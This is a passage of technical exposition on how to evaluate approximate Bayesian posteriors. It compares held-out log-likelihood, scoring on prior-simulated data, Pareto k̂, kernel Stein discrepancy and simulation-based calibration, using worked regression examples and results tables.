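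A referee suggested to Deshpande and colleagues that the disagreement should fade as the data grow if the model is correct, since the exact posterior then narrows onto the true parameters and its predictions approach the true distribution of the data. They accept the reasoning but think it helps little in practice, because nearly every real analysis is misspecified, and anyone with enough data to be certain of the parameters has little reason to compute a posterior.

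### Ten methods for neural networks

Yao and colleagues had found the same problem in 2019 with Bayesian neural networks, whose exact posterior has no formula. As a reference, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that uses gradients to make long moves, for 50,000 iterations on a network with one hidden layer of 50 units, and checked that it had mixed. They then fitted the same network with eight approximate inference methods and two non-Bayesian ones, dropout and ensembles. The approximate methods used the same prior, and the noise level was set to its true value. They ran each method from 20 starting points and kept the run with the best validation log-likelihood.

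In one dataset, the outcomes follow 0.1x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the training inputs lie between −4 and −1 or between 1 and 4. The 200 test inputs are spread evenly from −4 to 4, so about a quarter of them fall in the gap between −1 and 1, where there is no training data. The other dataset follows −(1 + x) sin(1.2x), which has much larger swings, and has only two training points between −2 and 2. The table shows some of the results, where higher log-likelihoods are better. SGHMC and SGLD are samplers that compute gradients on small batches of data, and probabilistic backpropagation uses an independent Gaussian for each weight.

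| Method | Gap data: test log-likelihood | Gap data: width of 95% interval | Sparse data: test log-likelihood | Sparse data: coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (reference) | −0.42 | 3.09 | −1.40 | 86% |
| SGHMC | −0.53 | 3.71 | −1.27 | 86% |
| SGLD | −0.28 | 2.06 | −3.60 | 75% |
| Ensemble | −0.27 | 2.12 | −6.65 | 84% |
| Bayes by backprop | −0.45 | 3.24 | −41.12 | 46% |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | −0.25 | 2.01 | −106.78 | 32% |

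On the gap data, seven of the ten methods outscored the reference. Probabilistic backpropagation scored best. Its intervals average 2.01 in width, and noise alone accounts for 1.96 of that, so its predictions include almost no uncertainty about the curve, even across the gap. SGHMC, which Yao and colleagues judged most similar to HMC, scored worst. Coverage doesn't distinguish the methods, because every method's 95% intervals contained all of the test outcomes.

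The reference scores worse because the prior allows more varied curves than the cubic needs. Its uncertainty widens in the gap, as the model's assumptions require, but the cubic passes smoothly through the middle, where a narrow prediction happens to be right. The test outcomes also seem to have been noise-free, since some methods' root mean squared errors are as low as 0.12, well below the noise level. Noise-free outcomes penalize wide predictions more than noisy ones would.

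On the sparse data, the prior's uncertainty roughly matches how much the real curve varies, and the scores are a much better guide. Probabilistic backpropagation falls from first place to last. HMC and SGHMC lead by a wide margin, and the difference between them is within the error bars. But black-box alpha, which is not in the table, outscored the ensemble, −5.41 against −6.65, although its predictions had twice the error and its interval widths varied widely between runs.

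Yao and colleagues conclude that such metrics don't separate the choice of model from the quality of inference. A low score can result from inaccurate inference or, even when inference is accurate, from a bad prior. They suggest building synthetic datasets on which exact inference is known to predict well, so that a poor score must result from inaccurate inference. Checking that a dataset qualifies requires running HMC, which is possible for a 50-unit network on 80 points but rarely for the models people want to evaluate.

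### Approximate Gaussian processes

Approximate Gaussian processes can also beat the exact model on held-out data. Ober, Artemev and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Baselines and Benchmarking Approximate Gaussian Processes*, give the example of FITC, a sparse approximation that mixes up uncertainty about the function with noise. This lets it fit noise that varies with the input, which the exact model cannot do, so it can predict better when the real noise varies.

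Test scores also depend on the kernel settings. Fitting an approximation may produce better settings than the exact method's optimiser found, worse ones, or ones that predict well but would never be chosen under the exact model. A table of test scores does not distinguish these cases.

Ober and colleagues consider it debatable whether such gains are desirable. A method that corrects a flaw in the model is a contribution in itself, but the flexibility that improves its fit to the data may also let it overfit elsewhere. They ask that papers report how close their approximations are to the exact solution wherever possible.

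For one popular variational method, this can be done without computing the exact solution. Lower and upper bounds on the log marginal likelihood both take little compute, and the gap between them bounds the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior. On a toy dataset of 200 points, the lower bound levelled off at 12 inducing points, and the upper bound converged with a few more than 16. On data with a sudden step, the bounds did not meet even with almost as many inducing points as observations.

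### When prediction is the goal

Someone who only wants good forecasts can reply that these examples show no failure, because the approximation with the higher score predicts better and the posterior it failed to match belongs to a wrong model.

Deshpande and colleagues largely grant this. They object to using test log-likelihood as a measure of posterior accuracy, but consider it a compelling measure for prediction. It is not the only measure for prediction, though, and others can favour a different model. They fitted two wrong models to 100,000 observations with Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The model with the right noise shape but a misplaced line had the higher log-likelihood, −1.389 against −1.420. The model with the right line but Gaussian noise had the smaller root mean squared error, 1.000 against 1.025, so a forecaster who cares about the mean would choose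 it despite its lower log-likelihood.

Even if we care about parameters rather than forecasts, the exact posterior of a wrong model can mislead. In the SWAG example, the best straight line through the curved data has a slope of −2, just outside the exact 95% interval of [−1.96, −1.79]. Across repeated datasets of 500 points, the fitted slope would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a 95% interval that reflected this variation would be about 0.57 wide. The exact interval is only 0.17 wide because the model doesn't account for the curvature that scatters the points around the line. The tuned SWAG interval errs much further in the other direction, with a width of 5.2.

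More data makes the overconfidence worse. *Predictive variational inference* (Lai, Linero and Yao, 2024) gives an example where outcomes come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, but the model is N(θ, 1). As data accumulate, the exact posterior for θ narrows onto 0, so its prediction approaches N(0, 1) and the KL divergence from the real process approaches 0.81 nats. If θ instead kept a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation √3, the prediction would be N(0, 4), which is exactly right. The paper's method searches for such a distribution by optimising a proper score of the prediction averaged over θ.

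McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, turn this into a general principle. The Bayesian posterior is the distribution Q over parameters that minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ ∫ log p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n

The integral scores each parameter value separately and then averages the scores, so with enough data the best choice is to put all the probability on the single best value. Their alternative averages the predictions first and scores the result:

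−(1/n) Σᵢ log ∫ p(yᵢ | θ) dQ(θ) + KL(Q ‖ prior) / n

This posterior also narrows onto the true value when the model is correct, but when the model is wrong, it can settle on a spread of values that together predict better than any single one. McLatchie and colleagues argue that this is closer to what scientists mean by uncertainty. For example, the two main ways of measuring the expansion rate of the universe disagree, and collecting more of the same data does not make cosmologists surer of one value. However, the new posterior has no simple rule for updating when another observation arrives, whereas a Bayesian posterior can serve as the prior for the next step. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026), a follow-up, still criticizes the Bayesian posterior as optimal for a correct model but brittle for a wrong one.

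Farquhar also questions whether exact inference should be the standard. Under the classical arguments that Bayesian reasoning is uniquely rational, any method that is not exact is irrational, so these arguments cannot rank two approximations. He would instead test methods for particular abilities, such as updating on data that arrive in sequence or choosing which data points to label next. But he found that the usual benchmarks for these abilities contain difficulties unrelated to the posterior, which can distort the comparison.

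These arguments justify choosing a forecaster by its score and replacing the Bayesian posterior with one designed for prediction. They do not show that a high score implies an accurate posterior or trustworthy parameters. In the example where the noise grows with x, the high-scoring approximation spreads the slope from −0.29 to 1.99. This spread is wrong as a description of variation between cases, because the slope is 1 for all of them. It is also far too wide as a description of uncertainty about a single slope, because 100 observations locate the slope much more precisely.

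### When the test data come from the model's own prior

There is a setting in which the log score does measure the quality of inference. The tester stops using real data and simulates everything from the model:

1. Draw parameters θ from the prior.
2. Draw a dataset D from the model with those parameters.
3. Draw a new outcome y at an input x from the same parameters.
4. Give D and x to each method, and score its prediction q(y | x, D) against y.
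5. Repeat with fresh parameters, and average.

A method sees D but not θ. Over all the simulations that produce a particular D and x, the new outcome is distributed according to the exact posterior predictive distribution p(y | x, D), because that is the distribution of y given D when θ came from the prior. The expected gap in log score between the exact prediction and an approximation is therefore

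E[log p(y | x, D) − log q(y | x, D)] = E[ ∫ p(y | x, D) log (p(y | x, D) / q(y | x, D)) dy ] = E[KL(p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D))]

where the last two expectations run over x and D. The gap is the average KL divergence from the exact prediction to the approximate one. As with any two log scores on the same outcomes, the unknown p cancels when two approximations are compared, so a tester can rank them without knowing it. The same identity underlies the training loss of prior-data fitted networks. Foong and colleagues proved a version for several outcomes scored together, in which the exact predictor is the only one that reaches the best possible average.

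The ten-point example does not contradict this result, because it skips steps 1 and 5. Its 10,000 test cases all come from one true parameter and are predicted from one training dataset. That parameter, (−2, −1), is also unusual. The prior gives the slope and intercept a correlation of 0.9, and only about 2.5% of its draws are as far out. Testing on many datasets from the same parameter would not be enough, since a method that always returned that parameter would get the best score without learning anything from the data.

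The slope example shows the effect of averaging. The table gives expected log scores (lower is better) at x = 1, after one observation of y = 1, for three methods that return the correct posterior mean but different variances. In the last column, the true slope follows the exact posterior N(0.5, 0.5), as it does across simulations that produce this observation.

| Variance returned for the slope | True slope 0.8 | True slope 2 | True slope drawn from the prior, given y = 1 |
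|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.462 | 2.453 | 1.650 |
| 0.5 (exact) | 1.485 | 2.205 | 1.622 |
| 2.25 | 1.676 | 2.008 | 1.739 |

For a fixed slope, the best-scoring variance was the squared error of the posterior mean. That squared error averages exactly 0.5 when the slope follows the posterior, so the exact variance scores best on average. The other two methods score worse by 0.028 and 0.117 nats, which are their KL divergences from the exact prediction. Lai and colleagues trace the result that the Bayesian prediction is optimal on average over the posterior for a given dataset to Aitchison's 1975 work.

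The paired scores of the exact method and the overconfident method differ by two standard errors after about 350 simulated datasets with one test outcome each. With a single dataset and a true slope of 0.8, more test outcomes would only make the tester more certain of the wrong ranking.

Müller and colleagues applied the identity to Gaussian processes with a prior over the kernel settings, for which the exact prediction has no formula. Their network had a lower average loss than two standard approaches, choosing a single best setting and sampling settings with a version of HMC, and ran at least 200 times faster than either. The sampler would approach the exact answer given enough time, so its loss was higher because its runs were limited in length.

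The same reasoning also applies to the Neural Testbed results of Osband and colleagues. The testbed draws its random networks from a known generator, so the difference between two methods' losses equals the difference between their average distances from exact Bayesian inference with that generator as the prior. On ten labels at once, the plain network is therefore 0.42 nats further from the exact answer than MCMC. On single labels, the difference is only 0.007 nats. A method with its own built-in prior also scores worse here if that prior differs from the generator.

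Researchers outside regression use the identity too. *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps* (2026) compares methods that estimate, from error signals, whether a quantum computer's stored information has flipped. For the smallest error-correcting code, the exact probabilities can be computed, and a neural network came close to them. For larger codes only the log loss is available, and a method based on matching error signals had a lower log loss, by about 0.004 bits per run in one case.

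The identity applies only when the score uses the method's actual predictive density, which means averaging the densities from all posterior draws and then taking the logarithm. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* takes the logarithm for each draw first and then averages. With Gaussian noise, this penalises any spread in the posterior, even the correct amount. In the slope example, the exact posterior would have an average loss of 1.919 under that rule, while a method that returned only the posterior mean would have a lower loss of 1.669.

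Good average predictions also don't show that the approximate posterior over the parameters is accurate. The method from the first section that halves the slope's variance and inflates the noise predicts perfectly at x = 1, so this test would detect no error there. If q(θ | D) can be evaluated, a tester can score the parameters that generated each dataset instead of the outcomes. The same derivation, with θ in place of y, shows that the expected gap is then the average KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation, which is 0.153 nats for this method.

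Rochussen and Fortuin also simulated data from their network's prior, but they measured the accuracy of weight posteriors differently. They used the gap between the log marginal likelihood and a variational method's lower bound, which equals the KL divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior. This equality holds for any dataset, but simulating the data avoided the effects of an ill-fitting prior and let them estimate the marginal likelihood by averaging the likelihood over prior draws. All the methods they compared became less accurate as the noise shrank.

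Testing on datasets simulated from the prior means running each method on many of them, which takes little compute for an amortised network but a lot for MCMC. The result is also an average over these datasets, which may look nothing like the real one. With a prior variance of 10,000 for the slope, most simulated slopes are larger than 60 in absolute value, so a method could rank first on those datasets and still handle slopes near 1 badly.

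## Checks that need only the unnormalised posterior

Tests on simulated data measure a method's average performance, but an analyst with one real dataset usually wants to know whether the approximation to that dataset's posterior is any good. The Pareto k̂ diagnostic and the kernel Stein discrepancy check this directly. Both start from the product of prior and likelihood, and the unknown marginal likelihood cancels.

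### What survives without the marginal likelihood

In the slope example, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.124 at θ = 0.5 and 0.097 at θ = 0. Without the constant 0.2197, nobody could turn either number into a posterior density, but their ratio, 1.28, is also the ratio of the posterior densities. Taking logarithms turns the constant into a separate term, −log p(D), whose derivative with respect to θ is zero. The gradient of the log posterior is therefore available too. Statisticians call it the score, although it has nothing to do with scoring forecasts. Here it is

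s(θ) = 1 − 2θ

These cancellations leave four usable quantities:

- the ratio of the posterior densities at two parameter values, which drives MCMC;
- the gradient of the log posterior at any parameter value;
- the ratio of the posterior density to an approximation's density, up to one unknown factor that is the same for every θ;
- the difference between two approximations' KL divergences to the posterior.

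The last check compares variational lower bounds. The gap between each bound and log p(D) is the KL divergence between the approximation and the true posterior. If one approximation's bound is 3 nats higher than another's, its divergence is 3 nats smaller, but both approximations could still be very poor. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, call the bound "next to useless" for judging how well a fit has worked. They also warn that its unknown constant can change when the model is reparametrised.

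### Importance ratios and their tail

Their alternative uses the importance weights introduced earlier, here called ratios, for draws of θ from the approximation q:

r = p(D | θ) p(θ) / q(θ)

When q is too narrow, a few of these ratios are very large, and the tail index k measures how heavy the upper tail of their distribution is. For positive k, the probability that a ratio exceeds x falls roughly like x^(−1/k), so only moments of order below 1/k are finite. The variance is infinite when k ≥ 0.5. Multiplying every ratio by the same constant does not change k.

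The Gaussian case has a formula. Suppose the posterior has variance v and the approximation has the same mean m but a smaller variance u. Write θ = m + z√u, where z is standard normal. Then

r = C exp(k z²/2), with k = 1 − u/v

The probability that z²/2 exceeds t falls roughly like e^(−t), so the ratios have the tail x^(−1/k). An approximation with half the posterior's variance therefore has k = 0.5, and one with a quarter of it has k = 0.75. If the approximation is wider than the posterior, the ratios are bounded.

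For other posteriors one estimates k from draws. The estimate is written k̂.

1. Draw S values of θ from the approximation and compute their ratios.
2. Take the M largest, where M is the smaller of S/5 and 3√S. For 10,000 draws, M is 300.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for tails, to those M ratios. Its shape parameter is k̂.
4. If k̂ is below 0.7, replace the M largest ratios with smoothed values from the fitted distribution, and use all the ratios as weights to correct the approximation.

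The 0.7 threshold began as an empirical rule. A revised version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced the smoothing, gives a justification. Keeping the error of a weighted average to about 10% takes roughly 10^(1/(1−k)) draws, which is 100 at k = 0.5, about 2,200 at 0.7, 10,000 at 0.75 and ten billion at 0.9. Above 0.7, bias also dominates the error, so the usual standard error is no longer reliable. Solving for k gives a limit of 1 − 1/log₁₀(S) for S draws, which is 0.5 for 100 draws and 0.67 for 1,000.

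Yao, Vehtari and colleagues computed k̂ for a linear regression with 100 predictors and 10,000 observations, fitted with a variational method that treats all parameters as independent. k̂ was 0.61 with a strict stopping rule and 4.4 with the software's default rule, which stopped the optimiser too early.

In logistic regressions, increasing the correlation between predictors made the mean-field approximation worse but prediction easier. The held-out log-likelihood therefore rose as the fit deteriorated, and the approximation outscored the exact posterior. k̂ did reveal the problem, as the gap between the two held-out log-likelihoods widened sharply at around k̂ = 0.7.

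### Many parameters

Correlation between parameters raises k quickly. For two Gaussian parameters with correlation ρ, the independent approximation from variational inference has k = |ρ|. If every pair of parameters has correlation 0.5, k is 0.5 for two parameters, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten. *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (2021) estimates k̂ for a correlated Gaussian of this kind as the dimension grows.

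Small errors also add up when the parameters are uncorrelated. Suppose a posterior has 1,000 independent Gaussian parameters and the approximation makes each variance 10% too small. The importance ratios multiply across parameters, so 10,000 weighted draws are worth about 20 exact ones, even though the formula gives k = 0.1, which looks harmless.

The theoretical k is too optimistic here because it describes a tail that no realistic number of draws would reach. The estimate k̂ is more useful because it describes the draws at hand. Vehtari and colleagues showed this with a Gaussian target and a Student-t proposal, whose heavier tails guarantee bounded ratios. In 1,024 dimensions the bound is about 10⁷⁷, far above any ratio they observed. Even at 128 dimensions, only a few of 10,000 draws had non-negligible weights. As the dimension grew, k̂ rose past 0.7, although the theoretical k stayed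 below zero.

Better proposals can lower k̂. *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) simulated 50 regression datasets, each with 5,000 candidate predictors and 500 observations. None of the ordinary variational fits had a k̂ of 0.7 or less, but 50% to 68% of the fits did when their proposals were trained on an importance-weighted objective.

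### What a low k̂ does not show

k̂ measures whether reweighting can repair an approximation, which is not the same as how accurate the approximation is. In the slope example, N(0.5, 5) has ten times the posterior's variance, and it passes because its ratios are bounded. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) found a case in a standard hierarchical model where the approximation with a k̂ of 0.40 was less accurate than another with 0.55. It recommends k̂ only for deciding whether to trust the reweighting. The practical lesson is to do the reweighting, and not to report a low k̂ and then use the raw approximation.

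A high k̂ doesn't always mean that the point estimates are poor. In *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to supernovae, errors in the point estimates did not seem to correlate with k̂.

k̂ fails most seriously when the approximation misses a peak altogether. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues give the example of a posterior with 80% of its probability in one narrow peak and 20% in another far away. A Gaussian fitted to the larger peak gives ratios that all equal 0.8 p(D) instead of p(D). Because the ratios are constant, k̂ is 0, as if the fit were exact, and nobody can notice the missing factor without knowing p(D). They suggest restarting the fit from widely scattered points to see whether it always finds the same peak.

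### The Stein identity

The second check uses the gradient. For a posterior over one parameter and any smooth function g that doesn't grow too fast,

E[ g(θ) s(θ) + g′(θ) ] = 0, with θ drawn from the posterior

For a differentiable function g, multiplying g′(θ) + g(θ) · d/dθ log p(θ | y) by the posterior density p(θ | y) gives the derivative of g(θ)p(θ | y). The integral of that derivative over the whole line is the difference between the values of g(θ)p(θ | y) at the two ends, which is 0 if both values are 0. The posterior average of g′(θ) + g(θ) · d/dθ log p(θ | y) is therefore 0 for any such g, even when we can't compute integrals over the posterior.

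A tester can then average the bracket over draws from an approximation and measure how far the average is from 0. In the slope example, g(θ) = θ gives θ(1 − 2θ) + 1. This averages 0 under the exact posterior and 0.5 under N(0.5, 0.25), which has the right mean but half the right variance. The constant function g = 1 would miss this error because it gives 1 − 2θ, whose average depends only on the mean of θ.

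No single g catches every error. In *Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method* (2015), Jackson Gorham and Lester Mackey therefore took the largest deviation from 0 over a whole set of functions and called it a Stein discrepancy. Finding that maximum meant solving a linear program. Other researchers then found that for functions built from a kernel κ(θ, θ′), a measure of similarity between two parameter values, the maximum has a formula. For each pair of draws, compute

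h(θ, θ′) = s(θ) s(θ′) κ + s(θ) ∂κ/∂θ′ + s(θ′) ∂κ/∂θ + ∂²κ/∂θ∂θ′

The kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) is the square root of the average of h over all pairs of draws. With several parameters, h is the sum of the same expression for each parameter. The draws can come from any method, and unlike k̂, the KSD does not require the approximation to have a density.

The table compares the two checks on the slope example, using the kernel κ = (1 + (θ − θ′)²)^(−1/2). It gives the theoretical values for infinitely many draws. With 1,000 draws, even samples from the exact posterior have a KSD of about 0.05.

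| Approximation to N(0.5, 0.5) | k | KSD | KL divergence from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the variance | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| A quarter of the variance | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Mean too high by one posterior standard deviation | 0 | 1.26 | 0.50 |
| Ten times the variance | below 0 | 1.45 | 0.70 |

The KSD detects the wrong mean and the excessive width, both of which pass the k̂ check. But it ranks the four errors differently from the KL divergence, so it can't replace the KL divergence. Its value also depends on the units of the parameters, whereas k̂ stays the same under any smooth change of parameters. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the KSD to image reconstruction, advises comparing KSD values only within one task, because they depend on the posterior's sharpness and dimension.

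### Choosing the kernel

Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, proved that the check can fail if the kernel is poorly chosen. With the popular Gaussian and Matérn kernels in three or more dimensions, they constructed samples that spread ever further from a Gaussian target while the KSD fell to 0. These kernels shrink so fast with distance that samples far from the centre add almost nothing to the KSD.

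The recommended kernel is the inverse multiquadric, (c² + ‖θ − θ′‖²)^β with β between −1 and 0, which decays slowly as θ and θ′ move apart. For a large class of targets, including the posteriors of linear and logistic regression with Gaussian priors, the samples are guaranteed to converge to the posterior if the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) computed with this kernel falls to 0. The guarantee does not extend to targets whose log density has a bounded gradient, such as a Student-t distribution. Even where the guarantee holds, *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) cautions that the KSD can be a loose control on how far the samples are from the posterior.

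The choice of kernel makes a large difference in practice. Gorham and Mackey drew 500 points from a standard Gaussian and shifted one coordinate of each by a random amount between 0 and 1. In 25 dimensions, a test based on the Gaussian kernel detected the shift in 2% of simulations, while one based on the inverse multiquadric kernel detected it in all of them.

They also used the KSD to choose between two fast approximate samplers for a logistic regression with 51 parameters. One was about 10% faster per draw but had much worse draws according to the KSD. A long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which the KSD does not need, confirmed this. The KSD's computing time grows with the square of the number of draws, and 50,000 draws took up to 400 seconds on 16 cores. *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (2021) reviews faster versions that use random features instead of comparing every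 pair of draws.

### Blindness to the weights of separate peaks

The KSD can miss errors in how much probability the draws give to each of several well-separated peaks. Near one peak of a mixture, the posterior density is almost exactly that peak's weight times its shape. Taking the logarithm turns the weight into an added constant, which disappears from the gradient, as the marginal likelihood does. So the gradient at the draws is nearly the same whether the peak holds 10% of the probability or 90%.

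Nearby peaks cause no problem, because the gradient between them depends on their weights. Gorham and Mackey sampled only one of two Gaussian peaks three standard deviations apart, and the KSD stayed well above 0. In *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, Liu, Duncan and Gandy (2023) moved the peaks further apart and drew 1,000 points from one of them. At a distance of six standard deviations or more, the test rejected the sample about 5% of the time, as often as it would reject a sample from the full distribution. They proved that the number of draws needed to detect the missing peak grows exponentially with the square of the distance.

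To fix this, they move the draws before testing them, using MCMC steps that leave the true posterior unchanged but propose jumps from one peak to another. A correct sample stays correct, while a sample with the wrong weights gets distorted in places where the gradient can reveal it. This raised the detection rate to almost 100% in the two-peak example. In a harder problem, inferring the positions of four sensors from noisy distances, a badly tuned sampler had missed some peaks. One version of the new test rejected its output in 8 of 10 runs, and the ordinary KSD test rejected it in none.

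The method needs the locations of the peaks, which the tester finds by running an optimiser from many starting points. Liu and colleagues concede that finding them can be extremely hard in high dimensions. If the search misses a peak, neither the KSD nor k̂ will detect it.

### Which regression models these checks suit

Both checks need a prior density and a likelihood that we can evaluate. Classical regression models have both, and so do Gaussian processes with a prior on their kernel settings. For these Gaussian processes, the marginal likelihood given the settings has a closed form, so evaluating the unnormalised posterior over the settings takes one matrix inversion per draw.

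These checks also apply to Bayesian neural networks, since their prior and likelihood are explicit, but their posteriors have many peaks. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged. With 50 tanh units, whose signs can also be flipped, each solution has about 10⁷⁹ equivalent copies. An approximation can miss these copies without harming predictions, because they all represent the same function. Neither check can distinguish this from missing a peak that represents a different function, which does harm predictions. According to *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!* (2026), common approximations typically centre on a single local optimum, so they normally miss other peaks.

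Network size is the other obstacle. Judging by the example with 1,000 parameters, importance weights computed over a whole network will give a high k̂ for nearly any approximation, including ones that predict well. Work on importance sampling for posteriors with several peaks still uses tiny networks. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026), for example, uses one with two hidden neurons and seven parameters.

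Neural processes and prior-data fitted networks usually can't be tested this way because they lack a prior density that can be evaluated. For a neural process, k̂ can still show whether the importance weights behind a likelihood estimate are too heavy-tailed to trust, but this checks only the estimate. Stein methods may eventually test predictions more directly. *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (2026) extends the KSD to conditional distributions, the form a regression prediction takes, though the extended version would still need a target whose gradient is known.

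Amortised networks that return a joint density over parameters are a better fit, provided the model's likelihood has a formula. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (2024), the analyst accepts the reweighted draws for a dataset if k̂ is at most 0.7, and otherwise moves on to a method that needs more computation. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) applied the same correction to several datasets. Reweighting fixed a slight bias in the network's posterior for some of them, but for others the posterior was too far off to repair. One dataset had a k̂ of 0.76, and according to the paper, reweighting should work at that value given enough draws. By the formula of Vehtari and colleagues, about 15,000 draws are enough.

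## Testing posteriors on simulated data with known parameters

The Pareto diagnostic and the kernel Stein discrepancy need densities or gradients, which simulators and most amortised networks don't provide. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) needs only random draws of parameters from the prior, datasets from the model, and parameters from the approximation under test. It can compare the approximation with the exact posterior even when that posterior can't be computed, because the parameters that generated each simulated dataset are one exact draw from its posterior.

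### One exact draw per dataset

Bidirectional Monte Carlo starts its reverse runs from the parameter that generated the data, which is an exact posterior draw. Multiplying Bayes' rule through by the marginal likelihood shows why:

p(θ) p(D | θ) = p(D) p(θ | D)

The left side describes drawing a parameter θ* from the prior and then a dataset D from the model, and the right side describes drawing D first and then θ* from its posterior.

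Suppose a method returns L independent draws for D. If the method is exact, θ* is equally likely to have any rank among them, as an outcome is among draws from a correct forecast. This holds for every D, so a tester can pool the ranks from different datasets:

1. Draw θ* from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset D from the model with θ*.
3. Run the method on D and collect L posterior draws.
4. Count the draws that are smaller than θ*. This count is the rank.
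5. Repeat with fresh parameters, and check whether the ranks are uniform between 0 and L.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) gave the procedure this rank-based form. An earlier version, by Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), treated the fraction of draws below the known parameter θ* as a continuous number. It raised a false alarm on a linear regression that the software had fitted correctly, while the rank-based version did not. If a parameter is discrete, θ* can tie with some of the draws, and the tester then picks its rank among them at random.

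Testing on a single true value is not enough. Suppose the true slope in the slope example is 0 and the observation at x = 1 is 2.5. The exact 90% interval, from 0.09 to 2.41, excludes 0. A faulty program that uses a variance of 10 for both the prior and the noise gives an interval from −2.4 to 4.9, which includes 0. Talts and colleagues use a similar example to argue for drawing the true values from the prior.

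### Reading the ranks

Rank histograms are interpreted like PIT histograms, so a U shape again suggests distributions that are too narrow. Consecutive MCMC draws are correlated, which produces spikes at both ends of the histogram even when the sampler is correct, so testers keep only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent.

If a posterior has the right mean but half the right standard deviation, its 90% interval extends only 0.82 true standard deviations to each side of the mean and contains θ* in about 59% of simulations. An error this large is obvious after a few dozen datasets. A standard deviation that is 10% too small is harder to detect, because the interval still has 86% coverage and the gap from 90% reaches two standard errors only after about 240 datasets.

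Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 ranks per bar and 1,023 draws per dataset, so that the 1,024 possible ranks divide evenly among the bars. They add a grey band that each bar should stay inside 99% of the time. With 50 bars, at least one will leave its band in roughly a third of tests even if nothing is wrong.

A cumulative plot avoids this problem. It shows, for each p between 0 and 1, the fraction of ranks that are at most p times the maximum, minus p, so the ideal curve is a flat line at zero. A simultaneous 95% band contains the whole curve in 95% of tests when the ranks are uniform. With 100 simulations, this band can extend 0.13 either side of zero. If the posterior has half the right standard deviation, the curve rises to 0.16 near p = 0.09 and falls to −0.16 near p = 0.91, so the error would be visible. A posterior that is too wide gives the mirror image, and a biased one gives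 a curve that stays on one side of zero.

*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) recommends adding a coverage plot, which shows how often central intervals contain θ* at each stated level. The plot is more sensitive to errors in width and less sensitive to bias.

Non-uniform ranks can come from a poor algorithm, a bug in the code that fits the model, or a simulator that doesn't match that code, and no plot shows which of these is the cause.

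### Wrong posteriors that pass

Uniform ranks do not prove that a posterior is right. In the slope example at x = 1, a method that ignores the data and always returns the prior, N(0, 1), passes the check. The true slope also comes from N(0, 1), so it is equally likely to have any rank among the draws.

The tester can detect this method's error by ranking a different quantity, such as the squared residual (y − θ)². At the true slope, the residual is the noise, so its square averages 1. A draw from the prior is independent of y, which has variance 2, so y − θ has variance 3 and its square averages 3. The squared residual at the true slope exceeds the one at a random draw only 30% of the time, instead of 50%. After about 20 datasets, the average rank is three standard errors too low.

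The table applies the same calculation to other faulty methods. The average for the true slope is 1 in both of the last two columns. In this example, the ranks of a squared quantity are uniform exactly where the draws also average 1.

| Method returns | Coverage of 90% interval for θ | Average of (y − θ)² over draws | Average of θ² over draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, N(y/2, 0.5) | 90% | 1 | 1 |
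| The prior, N(0, 1) | 90% | 3 | 1 |
| Posterior without the prior, N(y, 1) | 90% | 1 | 3 |
| Half the standard deviation, N(y/2, 0.125) | 59% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Wrong sign, N(−y/2, 0.5) | 54% | 5 | 1 |

The third method uses the data but leaves out the prior. It passes the check on θ, because θ − y is the noise with its sign reversed, and it also passes the check on the squared residual. It fails only the check on θ².

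The last row shows how SBC differs from a check that researchers often confuse with it. That check compares the average of a method's posteriors over simulated datasets with the prior, because exact posteriors average to the prior. The method with the wrong sign passes it, since its posteriors also average to N(0, 1), but fails SBC because its ranks on θ are far from uniform.

### Choosing what to rank

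SBC can detect a method that returns the prior if it ranks suitable functions of both the parameters and the data. The ranks of any such function are uniform when the posterior is correct. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) prove in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that when the posterior is wrong, at least one function has non-uniform ranks, namely the exact posterior density divided by the density the method returns. Many researchers believed that SBC could never detect a method that returns the prior, which they trace to the habit of ranking only the parameters.

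That ratio explains the table, although computing it requires the exact posterior. For the method that returns the prior, the ratio is the likelihood times a factor that does not depend on θ, so ranking by it is the same as ranking by the squared residual in reverse. For the method that leaves out the prior, the ratio depends on θ only through the prior density, so θ² fails.

Modrák and colleagues tested several quantities on a model with two unknown means, a correlation of 0.8 between them, and three observed pairs of data. When the method returned the prior instead of the posterior, the joint likelihood of all the data showed large discrepancies after a handful of simulations, while the parameters' ranks stayed uniform. Those ranks were strongly non-uniform among datasets with high averages and among those with low averages, but the errors cancelled when the two halves were combined.

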